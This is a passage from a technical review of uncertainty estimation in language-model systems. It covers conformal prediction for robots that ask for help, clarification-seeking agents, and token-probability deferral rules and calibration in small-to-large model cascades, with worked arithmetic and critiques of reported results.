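With *N* examples, the method takes the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Here *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65. The robot therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If they get 0.80 and 0.12, it keeps only the plastic bowl and uses it without asking.

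This works because, if all ten cases come from the same source, the score of the right option in a new case is equally likely to land in any of the ten places when sorted with the nine earlier scores. The robot discards the right option only if its score is above 0.65, which puts it in ninth or tenth place, so the chance of discarding it is 2 in 10. This holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or uninformative.

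### What the guarantee covers

The basic guarantee is

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε,

if the solved examples and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. The probability is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over new cases, so a particular set can be unlucky. With nine examples and ε = 20%, about one set in a hundred would keep the right option less than 46% of the time.

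Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter guarantee that, with 99% probability over the choice of examples, the robot succeeds in at least 1 − ε of new cases. Guaranteeing 85% success this way requires setting the threshold as if the target were about 89%. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the lowest probability assigned to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

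The researchers tested KnowNo on a robot arm sorting toy food according to a person's partly unknown tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The method they compared it with adds options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. They set that total so that both methods planned equally well in simulation.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
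|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than the comparison method, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. Ren and colleagues had made many of the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often. In the kitchen, the robot failed to complete some tasks it had planned correctly, because its physical actions succeeded only about 86% of the time. The guarantee assumes they always succeed.

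### What the guarantee leaves open

An average of 85% can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. If 80% of instructions are routine and the robot gets 99% of them right, it can meet the target while getting only 29% of the others right. Fetching the wrong soda and putting a metal bowl in the microwave also count as equally bad failures under the guarantee. If the robot moves to a home with different objects or ways of speaking, the old examples may no longer represent the new cases, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

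The guarantee also doesn't mean that the robot will succeed 85% of the time when it acts without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking on 33% of tasks. The guarantee allows failures on 15% of all tasks, and those failures could all fall within that 33%, so the robot could be wrong on up to 45% of the tasks where it doesn't ask.

If the uncertainty signal is poor, conformal prediction maintains the success rate by making the robot ask the user more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of the options, the share of right plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%. The guarantee covers the success rate but not the number of questions, so a robot that always asked could also meet it.

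The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If the robot asks for help on 67% of tasks and people choose the wrong option 10% of the time, the success rate could fall by nearly 7 percentage points. Ren and colleagues suggest modelling human error in future work. I think the problem is bigger than it looks, because people who are asked about two thirds of tasks have a good reason to stop reading the questions carefully.

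### Asking users what they meant

Software agents face the same problem when they shop or book travel for someone. An agent has good reason to ask the user a question if its confidence is low because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size, but not if it is low because many products look alike.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents write two numbers at every step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. Agents asked for clarification if the incompleteness number reached a threshold. Matsnev used stated confidence because many commercial models don't expose token probabilities and because sampling several answers at every step would be slow and expensive.

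The test covered five models, including GPT-5.1, on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Matsnev measured F1, which combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. On the household tasks, separating the two numbers raised F1 by 73% on average compared with a single confidence score, and by 36% compared with a version that also kept its earlier scores. On the shopping tasks, separating them gave the highest F1 with all five models.

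These results show that the agents became better at recognising incomplete requests, but such requests may be much rarer in real use than in the tests. Suppose an agent asks for clarification on 80% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones. If half of all requests are incomplete, 80% of its questions are justified. If only 5% are incomplete, 17% of its questions are justified and the rest waste the user's time.

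A question may not be worth asking if the answer won't change what the agent does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use its tools. If four flights are equally likely to be the one the user wants, the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 2 bits. Asking "morning or evening?" reduces it to 1 bit if two flights leave in the morning and two in the evening, but doesn't reduce it if all four leave in the morning.

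The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that works out whether its uncertainty comes from the request or from the state of the world, and then either asks the user or checks with a tool. For example, an agent booking a flight would ask whether the user prefers a morning flight, but would look up whether any seats are left.

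## Deciding from token probabilities when to use a larger model

When a model seems unsure of its answer, an application can pass the question to a larger model instead of searching or asking a person. In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers every question first, and a deferral rule decides whether to keep that answer or call the larger model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes cascades from routers, which pick a model before any model has answered. A cascade has more information than a router because it can use the token probabilities of the small model's answer.

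An answer of fifty tokens comes with fifty probabilities, though, and the rule needs a single number. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) compared ways of combining the probabilities on 17 tasks, from classifying film reviews to translation. They used Google's FLAN-T5 models, which date from 2022 and range from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Most of their results are for a cascade from the second-smallest model, Base, to the next size up, Large. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the arithmetic of combining probabilities is the same.

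### Cost and the deferral curve

Suppose the small model costs *c*₁ per question and the large one *c*₂. A question that stays with the small model costs *c*₁, and a deferred one costs *c*₁ + *c*₂, because the small model has already run. If the cascade defers a share *D* of questions,

average cost = *c*₁ + *D* × *c*₂.

With *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 10, deferring 30% of questions costs 4 per question on average, compared with 10 for sending every question to the large model. If the small model defers more than 90% of questions, the cascade costs more than the large model alone.

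The deferral curve plots accuracy (or translation quality) against the deferral rate as the threshold moves from deferring nothing to deferring everything. Every rule's curve starts at the small model's accuracy and ends at the large model's. Random deferral gives a straight line between the two, so if the small model gets 50% right and the large one 70%, deferring a random half gives 60%. A useful rule gives a curve above that line. Gupta and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, which is 0.60 for the straight line in this example. The curve depends only on the order in which a rule defers questions, so it measures ranking and not calibration.

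### Sum, average and quantile

For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, Gupta and colleagues computed these scores and deferred the questions with the lowest ones first:

- sum = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ
- average = sum / *n*
- quantile α = the log probability that lies a share α of the way up the list, sorted from lowest to highest

The 0 quantile is the minimum and the 0.5 quantile is the median. Raising *e* to the sum of the log probabilities gives the product of the probabilities, and raising *e* to their average gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. The table shows the scores for four invented answers.

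| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 tokens at 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 tokens, one at 0.05 and the rest at 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 5 tokens, one at 0.05 and the rest at 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The sum penalises long answers. It defers the answer with fifty tokens at 0.98 before the one with five tokens at 0.90, although the model was more confident about every token in the longer answer. The average corrects this but can hide a doubtful token. The long answer with one token at 0.05 has a geometric mean of 0.93, higher than the short answer with every token at 0.90. If the doubtful token is a wrong name or date, an average that high may leave the answer undeferred, whereas the minimum of 0.05 flags it. The same doubtful token lowers the geometric mean of a five-token answer to 0.54, so the average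 tends to defer short answers.

Gupta and colleagues found both biases when FLAN-T5 Base translated from French into English. Length did carry some information about quality. The longest translations often repeated a phrase many times, and a rule with perfect knowledge of both models' quality would also have deferred longer outputs somewhat more often. But the sum deferred them too often. The minimum was good at catching repetitions and unknown characters, which the model printed as "??". Like FLARE's search trigger, it also picks out long answers more often.

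The 0.8 quantile, by contrast, is low only when the model is unsure of most of the tokens. The model tended to become more confident as a translation went on, so this score picked out short, uncertain translations, such as headlines.

Some recent systems still use the average. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) describes a cascade that accepts any answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.22. A 50-token answer could pass with 24 tokens at 0.05 and the rest at 0.99.

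### Learning the rule from examples

No single quantile worked best on every task, so Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine several. Its 22 inputs are the sum, the average and 20 quantiles, spaced more closely at the low end. Quantiles turn an answer of any length into the same number of inputs, with the least likely tokens always represented in the same position. Giving the network the raw list of probabilities, padded with zeros, worked poorly in many cases.

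Both models answer up to 10,000 example questions per task to produce the network's training data. The target is 1 if the large model is right and the small one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation, the target is the difference between the two models' quality scores. The network therefore learns when deferring helps, which isn't the same as learning when the small model is wrong, because the large model may be wrong too. Once trained, the network needs only the small model's probabilities.

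A second version also uses the small model's final-layer activations, averaged over the answer, and the large model's early-layer activations for the first token. Getting the large model's activations means starting to run it on every question, and the deferral curve doesn't include that computation.

The table shows how much each rule changed the area under the deferral curve relative to random deferral, in per cent.

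| Task | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule | With representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 | +12.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 | +19.6 |
| German to French | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +3.6 | +3.7 |
| French to English | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.9 |
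| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| Last word of a passage (Lambada) | +3.4 | +3.2 | +3.4 | +1.0 | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +4.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

The learned rule was the most consistent, and it never did much worse than the best simple rule except on some of the TyDiQA questions. The sum was worse than random deferral on both MNLI and TriviaQA. The percentage changes on TriviaQA look large because the baseline is small. Both models rarely knew the answers, so random deferral had an area of only about 0.084, which the learned rule raised to 0.097. On MNLI, the learned rule raised the area from 0.644 to 0.711.

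Length bias probably doesn't explain the results on MNLI, where the answers are labels averaging about two tokens. After the first part of a label, the remaining tokens are nearly certain, so a high quantile may mostly reflect whether the small model produced a long label or a short one. If so, the network partly learned which labels the small model tends to get wrong, which is useful but has little to do with uncertainty.

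Simple rules were enough on several tasks. Answers in BoolQ and IMDb are a single token, so the sum, the average and every quantile are the same number, and a learned rule has nothing to combine. Lambada's answers average two tokens, and the sum did as well there as any other rule. The sum also beat the learned rule on the Swahili and Indonesian questions in TyDiQA, although the Swahili gap could be chance because that test had only 499 questions.

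Adding internal representations helped most with classification. On one set of deliberately difficult inference questions, the gain over random deferral rose from 6.6% to 12.5%. On MNLI, the AUROC for recognising questions where the large model did better rose from 0.86 with the quantiles to 0.92 with the small model's representations and 0.95 with both models'. The representations barely helped with translation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the large model's first token is very informative when the answer is one word, but not when the important word comes later.

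### Newer models

In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) tried the same simple rules on newer models, deferring to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They reported the best combination of small model and rule for each task, which makes the rules look slightly better than they are. Even so, the area was only 2.0% above random for reading comprehension, 1.4% for TriviaQA, 1.0% for news summaries and 0.2% for French-to-English translation. Several of the small models already translated at more than 98% of the large model's quality, so deferring could add very little.

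Soiffer and colleagues' own method runs several small models and defers when their answers disagree. It had a larger area than token probabilities on all these tasks except TriviaQA.

A developer can also train the small model for its role in the cascade. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a small model while ignoring every token that neither it nor the large model predicted correctly, so that the small model wouldn't waste capacity on material beyond both. The cascade used the ordinary average log probability to decide when to defer to the large model. With two of Google's PaLM 2 models, this training raised accuracy on a set of language-understanding tasks by about 2 percentage points for the same amount of computation.

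### When the small model's confidence is enough

Better ways of combining token probabilities can improve only the estimate of whether the small model is right. Suppose a cascade receives 100 questions about tax law and 100 about a company's unpublished plans. The small model answers half of each set correctly and has 50% confidence on every question, so it is perfectly calibrated. The large model is right on 95% of the tax questions but only 50% of the company questions, because its training data doesn't include the plans either.

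Only the tax questions are worth deferring, but the small model's confidence is the same for both kinds of question. With a budget of 100 deferrals, using confidence to choose which questions to defer is therefore no better than choosing at random, and the cascade gets 122.5 of the 200 questions right on average. Deferring just the tax questions gets 145 right, which the confidence rule could match only by deferring all 200. Even perfect calibration of the small model isn't enough to determine the value of deferring a question, because that value also depends on what the large model knows.

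Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to defer when

P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a deferral, measured in accuracy. A confidence rule uses only the second probability. It still gives the best possible deferral curve if ranking questions by the small model's chance of being right also ranks them by the difference between the models. This is the case when the large model is equally likely to be right on every question, since the small model's least certain answers then have the most to gain.

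The small model's confidence can identify which questions gain most from deferral even if the large model's accuracy varies. For example, if the small model is right on 90% of easy questions, 60% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones, and the large model is right on 95%, 85% and 70%, deferral gains 5, 25 and 40 percentage points. If the small model's confidence falls as questions get harder, deferring its least confident answers first sends the questions with the largest gains to the large model.

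Jitkrittum and colleagues showed, using image classifiers rather than language models, that confidence can also rank inputs in the wrong order for deferral. In one test, the larger classifier had trained mainly on pictures of dogs, and the confidence rule sent it pictures of other things, which it recognised poorly. In another, some classes had random labels in the training data, so neither classifier could do better than chance on them and deferring them didn't help. Confidence also did worse when classes that were rare in training became common in the test.

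Rules trained to predict the benefit of deferral did better in all three situations. With an ordinary, broadly trained second classifier and clean data, confidence worked about as well. A trained rule can't help much if the small model's output doesn't indicate where the large model fails. One of the trained rules tested also fitted its training examples closely but did poorly on new ones.

Comparing the two models' confidence directly would avoid the need to predict whether the large model will succeed. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses the difference between the two confidences and reports that calibrating them first improved the trade-off on several datasets. But getting the large model's confidence normally requires running it, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

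### Evidence from language models

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to read medical trials and judge whether a treatment had significantly changed an outcome. The model was close to perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017, and it was right on 92.7% of 1,218 questions. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters but no training on the task, was right on 87.5%.

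| Share deferred to Gemma 4 | Least confident first | Random | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 95.7% |

Deferring the small model's least confident 10% of answers to Gemma 4 may have helped slightly, but at 30% and 50%, deferring by confidence was worse than deferring at random. Gemma 4 corrected the small model on only 37 questions and was wrong on 100 that the small model had got right. Confidence is still useful for choosing which answers a human should review, since only 2.6% of the small model's most confident 80% of answers were wrong. A learned rule did no better than confidence, perhaps because it had few corrections to learn from, as the count of 37 in a test of this size suggests. Li's released model doesn't defer at all.

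When the larger model is clearly better, results also depend on the task. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested small and larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 on multiple-choice questions in four languages. It measured how well low confidence identified errors that the larger model would correct. The average AUROC was 0.705 for classifying topics, 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.510, close to chance, for a test of knowledge and reasoning.

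On about two thirds of the questions in the knowledge test, both models were wrong, but deferral could still have corrected many of the other errors. Sending the larger model the half of the questions on which the smaller model was least confident gave an accuracy of 20% to 25%, depending on the model family. A perfect choice of which questions to send would have given 33% to 36%.

The hardest questions may not be the best ones to defer to a larger model. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's accuracy on 200 questions with the average accuracy of a Gemma and a Phi model. GPT-5.4 was 33 percentage points more accurate on the hardest group, 46 points on the next hardest and 31 points on the fairly easy group, but 6 points less accurate on the easiest. The pattern fits the theory, although each group had only 33 to 95 questions.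 The smaller models also got none of the hardest questions and all of the easiest ones right, which suggests that their own answers helped define the groups. That would make them look weaker on the hardest questions and stronger on the easiest than they really are.

Cascades vary in how much they lose by ignoring how well the large model would do. *RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for translation, using models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and sending 30% of sentences to the larger one. Choosing those sentences at random improved their translations by an average of 5.8 points on an automatic quality score. The improvement was 16.7 points when they were chosen with perfect knowledge of the small model's quality, and 19.5 with perfect knowledge of how much the larger model would improve each translation. Perfect knowledge of the small model's quality alone therefore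 gave about 80% of the possible improvement over random choice.

In practice, a rule has to predict these quantities. Luo and colleagues trained one predictor of the small model's quality and another of the gain, both using the small model's activations from before it translated anything. The first achieved 11.8 points and the second 12.1. Predicting the gain therefore helped a little, but both predictors lost far more because their predictions were inaccurate.

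## Testing and calibrating a routing system

A developer who has a signal for ranking questions still has to set a threshold for the cascade and check that it beats sending everything to the large model. UCCI (Kotte, 2026) is a cascade that estimates the small model's chance of error from its token probabilities before setting the threshold. Kotte tested it on search queries from a company's photo management software. The models had to turn each query into a structured record with up to six fields, such as the camera, the lens and the aperture.

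The small model had 4 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion. People had labelled 75,000 queries with the right records. Kotte used 30% of the queries to fit the calibration curve, 20% to choose the threshold and the remaining half to test the cascade.

### From raw confidence to a chance of error

For each token, UCCI takes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. It averages these gaps over the whole answer and subtracts the average from 1 to get an uncertainty score. A higher score means greater uncertainty, but a score of 0.06 doesn't mean a 6% chance of error.

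To convert the score, UCCI uses isotonic regression, which fits the error rates seen in the labelled examples with a curve that can never fall as the score rises. Suppose there are 100 queries at each of five scores:

| Raw uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 60 |
| Estimated chance of error | 5% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

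The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average error rate of 10%. The other groups keep their own rates.

UCCI then looks for the threshold that uses the least computing time per query, on average, while reaching a target accuracy on the validation queries. Kotte's target was an F1 of 0.91, where F1 combines the share of extracted fields that are right with the share of true fields that the model finds. The small model alone scored 0.847. The large one scored 0.932 but took 3.02 times as much computing time per query.

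Kotte reports that UCCI reached the target at a cost of 2.08, 31% less than using only the large model. But for a deferred query, this figure includes only the large model's cost, although the small model has already answered the query. The last two columns below follow from the reported costs.

| Method | Reported cost | Queries sent to the large model | Cost of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 |
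| Conformal threshold on the raw score | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 |
| Tuned confidence threshold | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 |
| Threshold on average token entropy | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 |
| Large model only | 3.02 | 100% | 3.02 |

When the costs of both models are counted, UCCI saves about 13% and the entropy threshold only 2%. Dou, Lian and Li (2026) show in *Conformal Cascade* that a two-model cascade is cheaper than the large model alone only if the share of queries the small model keeps is larger than the ratio of its cost to the large model's. In Kotte's test, the small model kept 46.5% of queries and cost 33.1% as much as the large one, and the difference between these figures is the 13% saving. Counting both models matters less when the large model is relatively more expensive. If it cost ten times as much as the small model, the saving would be about 37%, closer to the reported 42%.

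Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03, compared with 0.08 for temperature scaling. But Kotte measured these errors on the same queries used to fit the curve, which favours flexible methods like isotonic regression.

### What recalibration can't change

Calibration may not have produced any of the saving. In the example above, a developer could defer every query with an estimated chance of error over 20%, or every query with a raw score over 0.07. Both rules defer the same queries, so tuning the raw threshold on the labelled examples would work just as well.

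The conformal threshold in Kotte's comparison used the same raw score as UCCI, so the two methods ranked queries in the same order, apart from ties. Their costs differed because they put the threshold in different places, and both reached an F1 of 0.91 after rounding. The entropy threshold used a different signal, which may have ranked queries less well. Kotte concludes that calibration is the part of the system worth engineering, but none of the paper's cost comparisons isolates the effect of calibration.

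Any strictly monotone recalibration, meaning one where a higher raw score always gets a higher new score, keeps the questions in the same order, so it can't change AUROC or the deferral curve. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that, in its own comparison of signals, recalibration affects where to put the threshold but not which signal is preferable.

Isotonic regression preserves the order of the scores except where its fitted curve is flat, which creates ties and discards the order within each tied group. Histogram binning replaces each score with the error rate of its bin, and these rates can go up or down as the score increases, so the ranking can change. In the example, it would put the group with 8 errors ahead of the one with 12. This in effect creates a new signal, and with so few examples the new order could easily be noise.

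If a signal carries no information, isotonic regression assigns every question roughly the average error rate. Like signal B in the first section, the result is well calibrated but useless for ranking.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) fine-tuned seven models to recognise vulnerable or defective code, then tested 13 uncertainty signals with three recalibration methods. The methods often improved calibration, but confident mistakes remained confident, and decisions about which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person did not consistently improve. The most accurate model was right on only 64% of the vulnerability questions, so rescaling its confidence would not be enough to make those decisions reliable.

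Recalibration is still useful when a developer wants to calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and checks. Giving each task its own calibration curve can also improve the ranking across tasks, although the order within each task stays the same. Suppose 90% of answers are right at a raw confidence of 0.8 on customer emails, but only 60% are right at 0.9 on contracts. A system using the raw scores would defer the emails first. With separate curves, it would defer the contracts first, which is better if the large model can correct the errors.

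Improving the order of questions within a task requires a different signal or more training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests extra fine-tuning that lowers a small model's confidence in its wrong answers. Its cascade limits how often the small model keeps a question that it gets wrong but the large model would get right. The extra training reduced the share of questions sent to the large model by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the limit was 1% of questions, and by 27.7 points when it was 2%. Accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of always using the large model.

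### Limiting the errors a cascade accepts

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) starts from an acceptable rate of bad answers instead of a target accuracy. Its four models range from a small fine-tuned classifier to GPT-4 Turbo, which costs 800 times as much. A router picks the first model based on the query. If the average token uncertainty of that model's answer is above a threshold, the query goes to the next model up.

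The researchers tested RouteNLP on six tasks from finance, customer service and law. They set a separate threshold for each task and model from 500 solved examples, using conformal risk control, a relative of the conformal prediction in KnowNo. The guarantee they state is

P(the answer is below standard and the system accepts it) ≤ 5%,

provided that new queries come from the same distribution as the examples. As with KnowNo, the limit applies to all queries that the model answers, so the error rate among accepted answers can be higher.

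But the rule they describe for choosing the threshold doesn't provide this guarantee. It uses only the good answers among the examples, setting the threshold so that about 95% of them pass, which limits unnecessary deferrals. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 queries right and its uncertainty is no higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The threshold then accepts 57 of the good answers and 38 of the 40 bad ones, so the system accepts bad answers on 38% of queries. A rule that controls accepted errors has to count them directly. With 500 examples and a 5% limit, standard conformal risk control allows a threshold that accepts at most 24 bad answers, because (24 + 1) / 501 is just under 5%.

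Accepted errors were nevertheless below the limit on the benchmark, at 4.2% of queries, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 6.6%. The rate rose when the test queries no longer matched the examples:

| Test queries | Accepted errors | Cost relative to GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Different mix of tasks | 5.4% | 19.2% |
| Harder queries | 6.8% | 21.4% |
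| Different domain | 8.1% | 24.8% |

Costs also rose, which suggests that the models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar queries. The system deferred more of them, but not enough to stay within the limit. Even a correct conformal threshold would have lost its guarantee on these queries.

Guo and colleagues recalibrated the thresholds every week during an eight-week customer service pilot with about 5,000 queries a day, and accepted errors stayed at 4.8%. The system cost 58% less than GPT-4 Turbo alone. Reviewers judged 2.6% of 500 responses unacceptable, compared with 1.8% before, a difference of about four responses. The savings came partly from the cascade, but also from the router and extra training for the cheaper models. On the benchmark, removing the cascade made the system cheaper but lowered its quality by 1.9 points.

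Error limits for individual models can add up in a cascade. If two models each accept wrong answers on up to 5% of queries, the cascade could accept them on up to 10%. Dou and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for questions with a fixed set of options. They divide the permitted error rate by the number of models so that the cascade stays within it even in the worst case.

### Is the signal better than a guess from the question?

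Neither Kotte nor Guo and colleagues tested whether token uncertainty identifies anything beyond how hard a question looks. If it doesn't, a simple rule could route the questions before any model runs. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, audited their own experiments for this and found that one of their best results disappeared. They describe five errors of evaluation:

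- not stating whether a signal should predict all the small model's errors or only those that the large model would correct
- leaving out a baseline based on difficulty
- using a benchmark on which even a perfect router could barely beat the large model
- ignoring the cost of sampling several answers
- treating a result on one dataset as a general property of the signal

Their main signal was the semantic entropy of ten answers from the small model, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. They also tested average token confidence. On made-up arithmetic problems, the difficulty baseline was the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, both of which a simple program can read from the question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the baseline was the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. A real router wouldn't have that solution, so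 this baseline has an unfair advantage.

The table gives the AUROC of each signal. The researchers ran the arithmetic test twice on the same 96 problems.

| Test | Answer agreement | Token confidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, all errors | 0.83 and 0.87 | 0.43 and 0.43 | 0.84 and 0.83 |
| Arithmetic, errors the large model corrects | 0.61 and 0.67 | 0.41 and 0.38 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
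| GSM8K, all errors | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, errors the large model corrects | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

On arithmetic, sampling ten answers was no better at finding errors than counting digits and operations, and token confidence was worse than chance. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that harder problems lead to longer working with more predictable words, which raises average token confidence, but they didn't test this.

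Agreement did much better on GSM8K, where it beat the difficulty baseline by 0.22 at finding errors. Token confidence only matched the baseline on that measure, though it may have been better at finding errors that the large model would correct. The audit didn't combine either signal with difficulty, so it doesn't directly measure how much either signal would add to a router that already used difficulty.

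On GSM8K, the closest thing to a question-only baseline looked up similar questions among 150 earlier ones and checked whether the small model had got those right. Its AUROC for finding errors was 0.61, well below the AUROC for agreement. A version of this system predicted the large model's success on arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.91, because problems with similar text were similarly hard. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.52.

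Small tests also gave misleading results. In a pilot with 15 problems, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 for finding errors on arithmetic, but in the larger test it scored below chance on arithmetic. Drawing new samples from the same models on the same problems changed the AUROC of answer agreement by 0.04, so smaller differences between signals mean little.

### Room for improvement and the cost of sampling

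A router can be more accurate than the large model only if there are questions that the small model gets right and the large model gets wrong. These made up 2.1% of the arithmetic problems, so no signal could have raised accuracy by more than 2.1 percentage points over always using the large model. On GSM8K, the figure was 8.8%. This check takes little work and is worth doing before a long experiment, but it covers only accuracy, and a cascade that matches the large model at half the cost is useful even if it is no more accurate.

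In a trial run on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the small and large models were both wrong on 72% of questions, and the small one was never right where the large one was wrong. An application would do better to search for those facts than to ask a larger model.

On GSM8K, deferring the 56% of questions with the least agreement gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% for deferring at random. But the router had to generate ten small-model answers for every question. If a large-model answer costs 12 times as much as a small one, the average cost is

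10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7,

compared with 12 for using the large model every time. With five samples and a score that combined agreement with token confidence, deferring 40% of questions cost 9.8 and gave an accuracy of 50.8%. The cascade was then both cheaper and more accurate, although a lead of 2.4 points on 250 questions is only six questions, and the researchers compared the thresholds on those same questions.

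These results may also not be typical. The model answered only 48% of the school maths questions correctly, which is surprisingly low for one with 12 billion parameters. The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some of the working. If so, agreement could partly have been detecting unfinished answers.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A larger model can help when a smaller one lacks knowledge, but not when the question has no single right answer. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases using examples that several people have labelled independently.

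Suppose a small classifier gives "yes" a probability of 50% on every question in two groups. In the first group, the people who labelled each question are evenly split, so the questions are ambiguous. In the second, the labellers agree on each question, but the answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on both groups, so a tester needs several people's labels for each question to see that better knowledge would help with the second group.

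The method sorts examples into bins by the classifier's prediction and confidence. For each bin, it estimates the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge, and the extra loss caused by the classifier's ignorance. It then compares three actions:

- keeping the small model's answer, which costs both losses
- deferring, which costs the unavoidable loss plus a fee for the larger model
- declining to answer, which costs a fixed penalty

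If the loss is the squared error, with a penalty of 0.05 for deferring and 0.10 for declining, keeping the answer gives a loss of 0.25 in both groups. Deferring an ambiguous question gives 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, while declining gives only 0.10, so the system should decline to answer it. Deferring a question from the other group gives only 0.05, so the system should defer it. Someone who later changes either penalty can reuse the estimates without retraining.

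On artificial data that kept the two kinds of doubt separate, this worked much better than ranking by total uncertainty. On three real datasets, one of images and two for judging whether one sentence follows from another, most of the advantage disappeared once the researchers calibrated the classifier. The two kinds of doubt tended to rise together in these datasets, so ranking by total uncertainty was nearly as good.

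The choice of bins limits the method too. If ambiguous and difficult questions get the same prediction with the same confidence, they go into the same bin and the system treats them alike. Peale and colleagues also assume that the larger model's predictions are as good as perfect knowledge allows. A cascade for PopQA would need another category for questions that have a clear answer neither model knows.

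### When a third model helps

A developer with several models could add more steps to the cascade. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested this on five benchmarks with eight models, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o. For each budget, Bouchard used half of the questions to search for the best models and thresholds, and the other half to measure accuracy.

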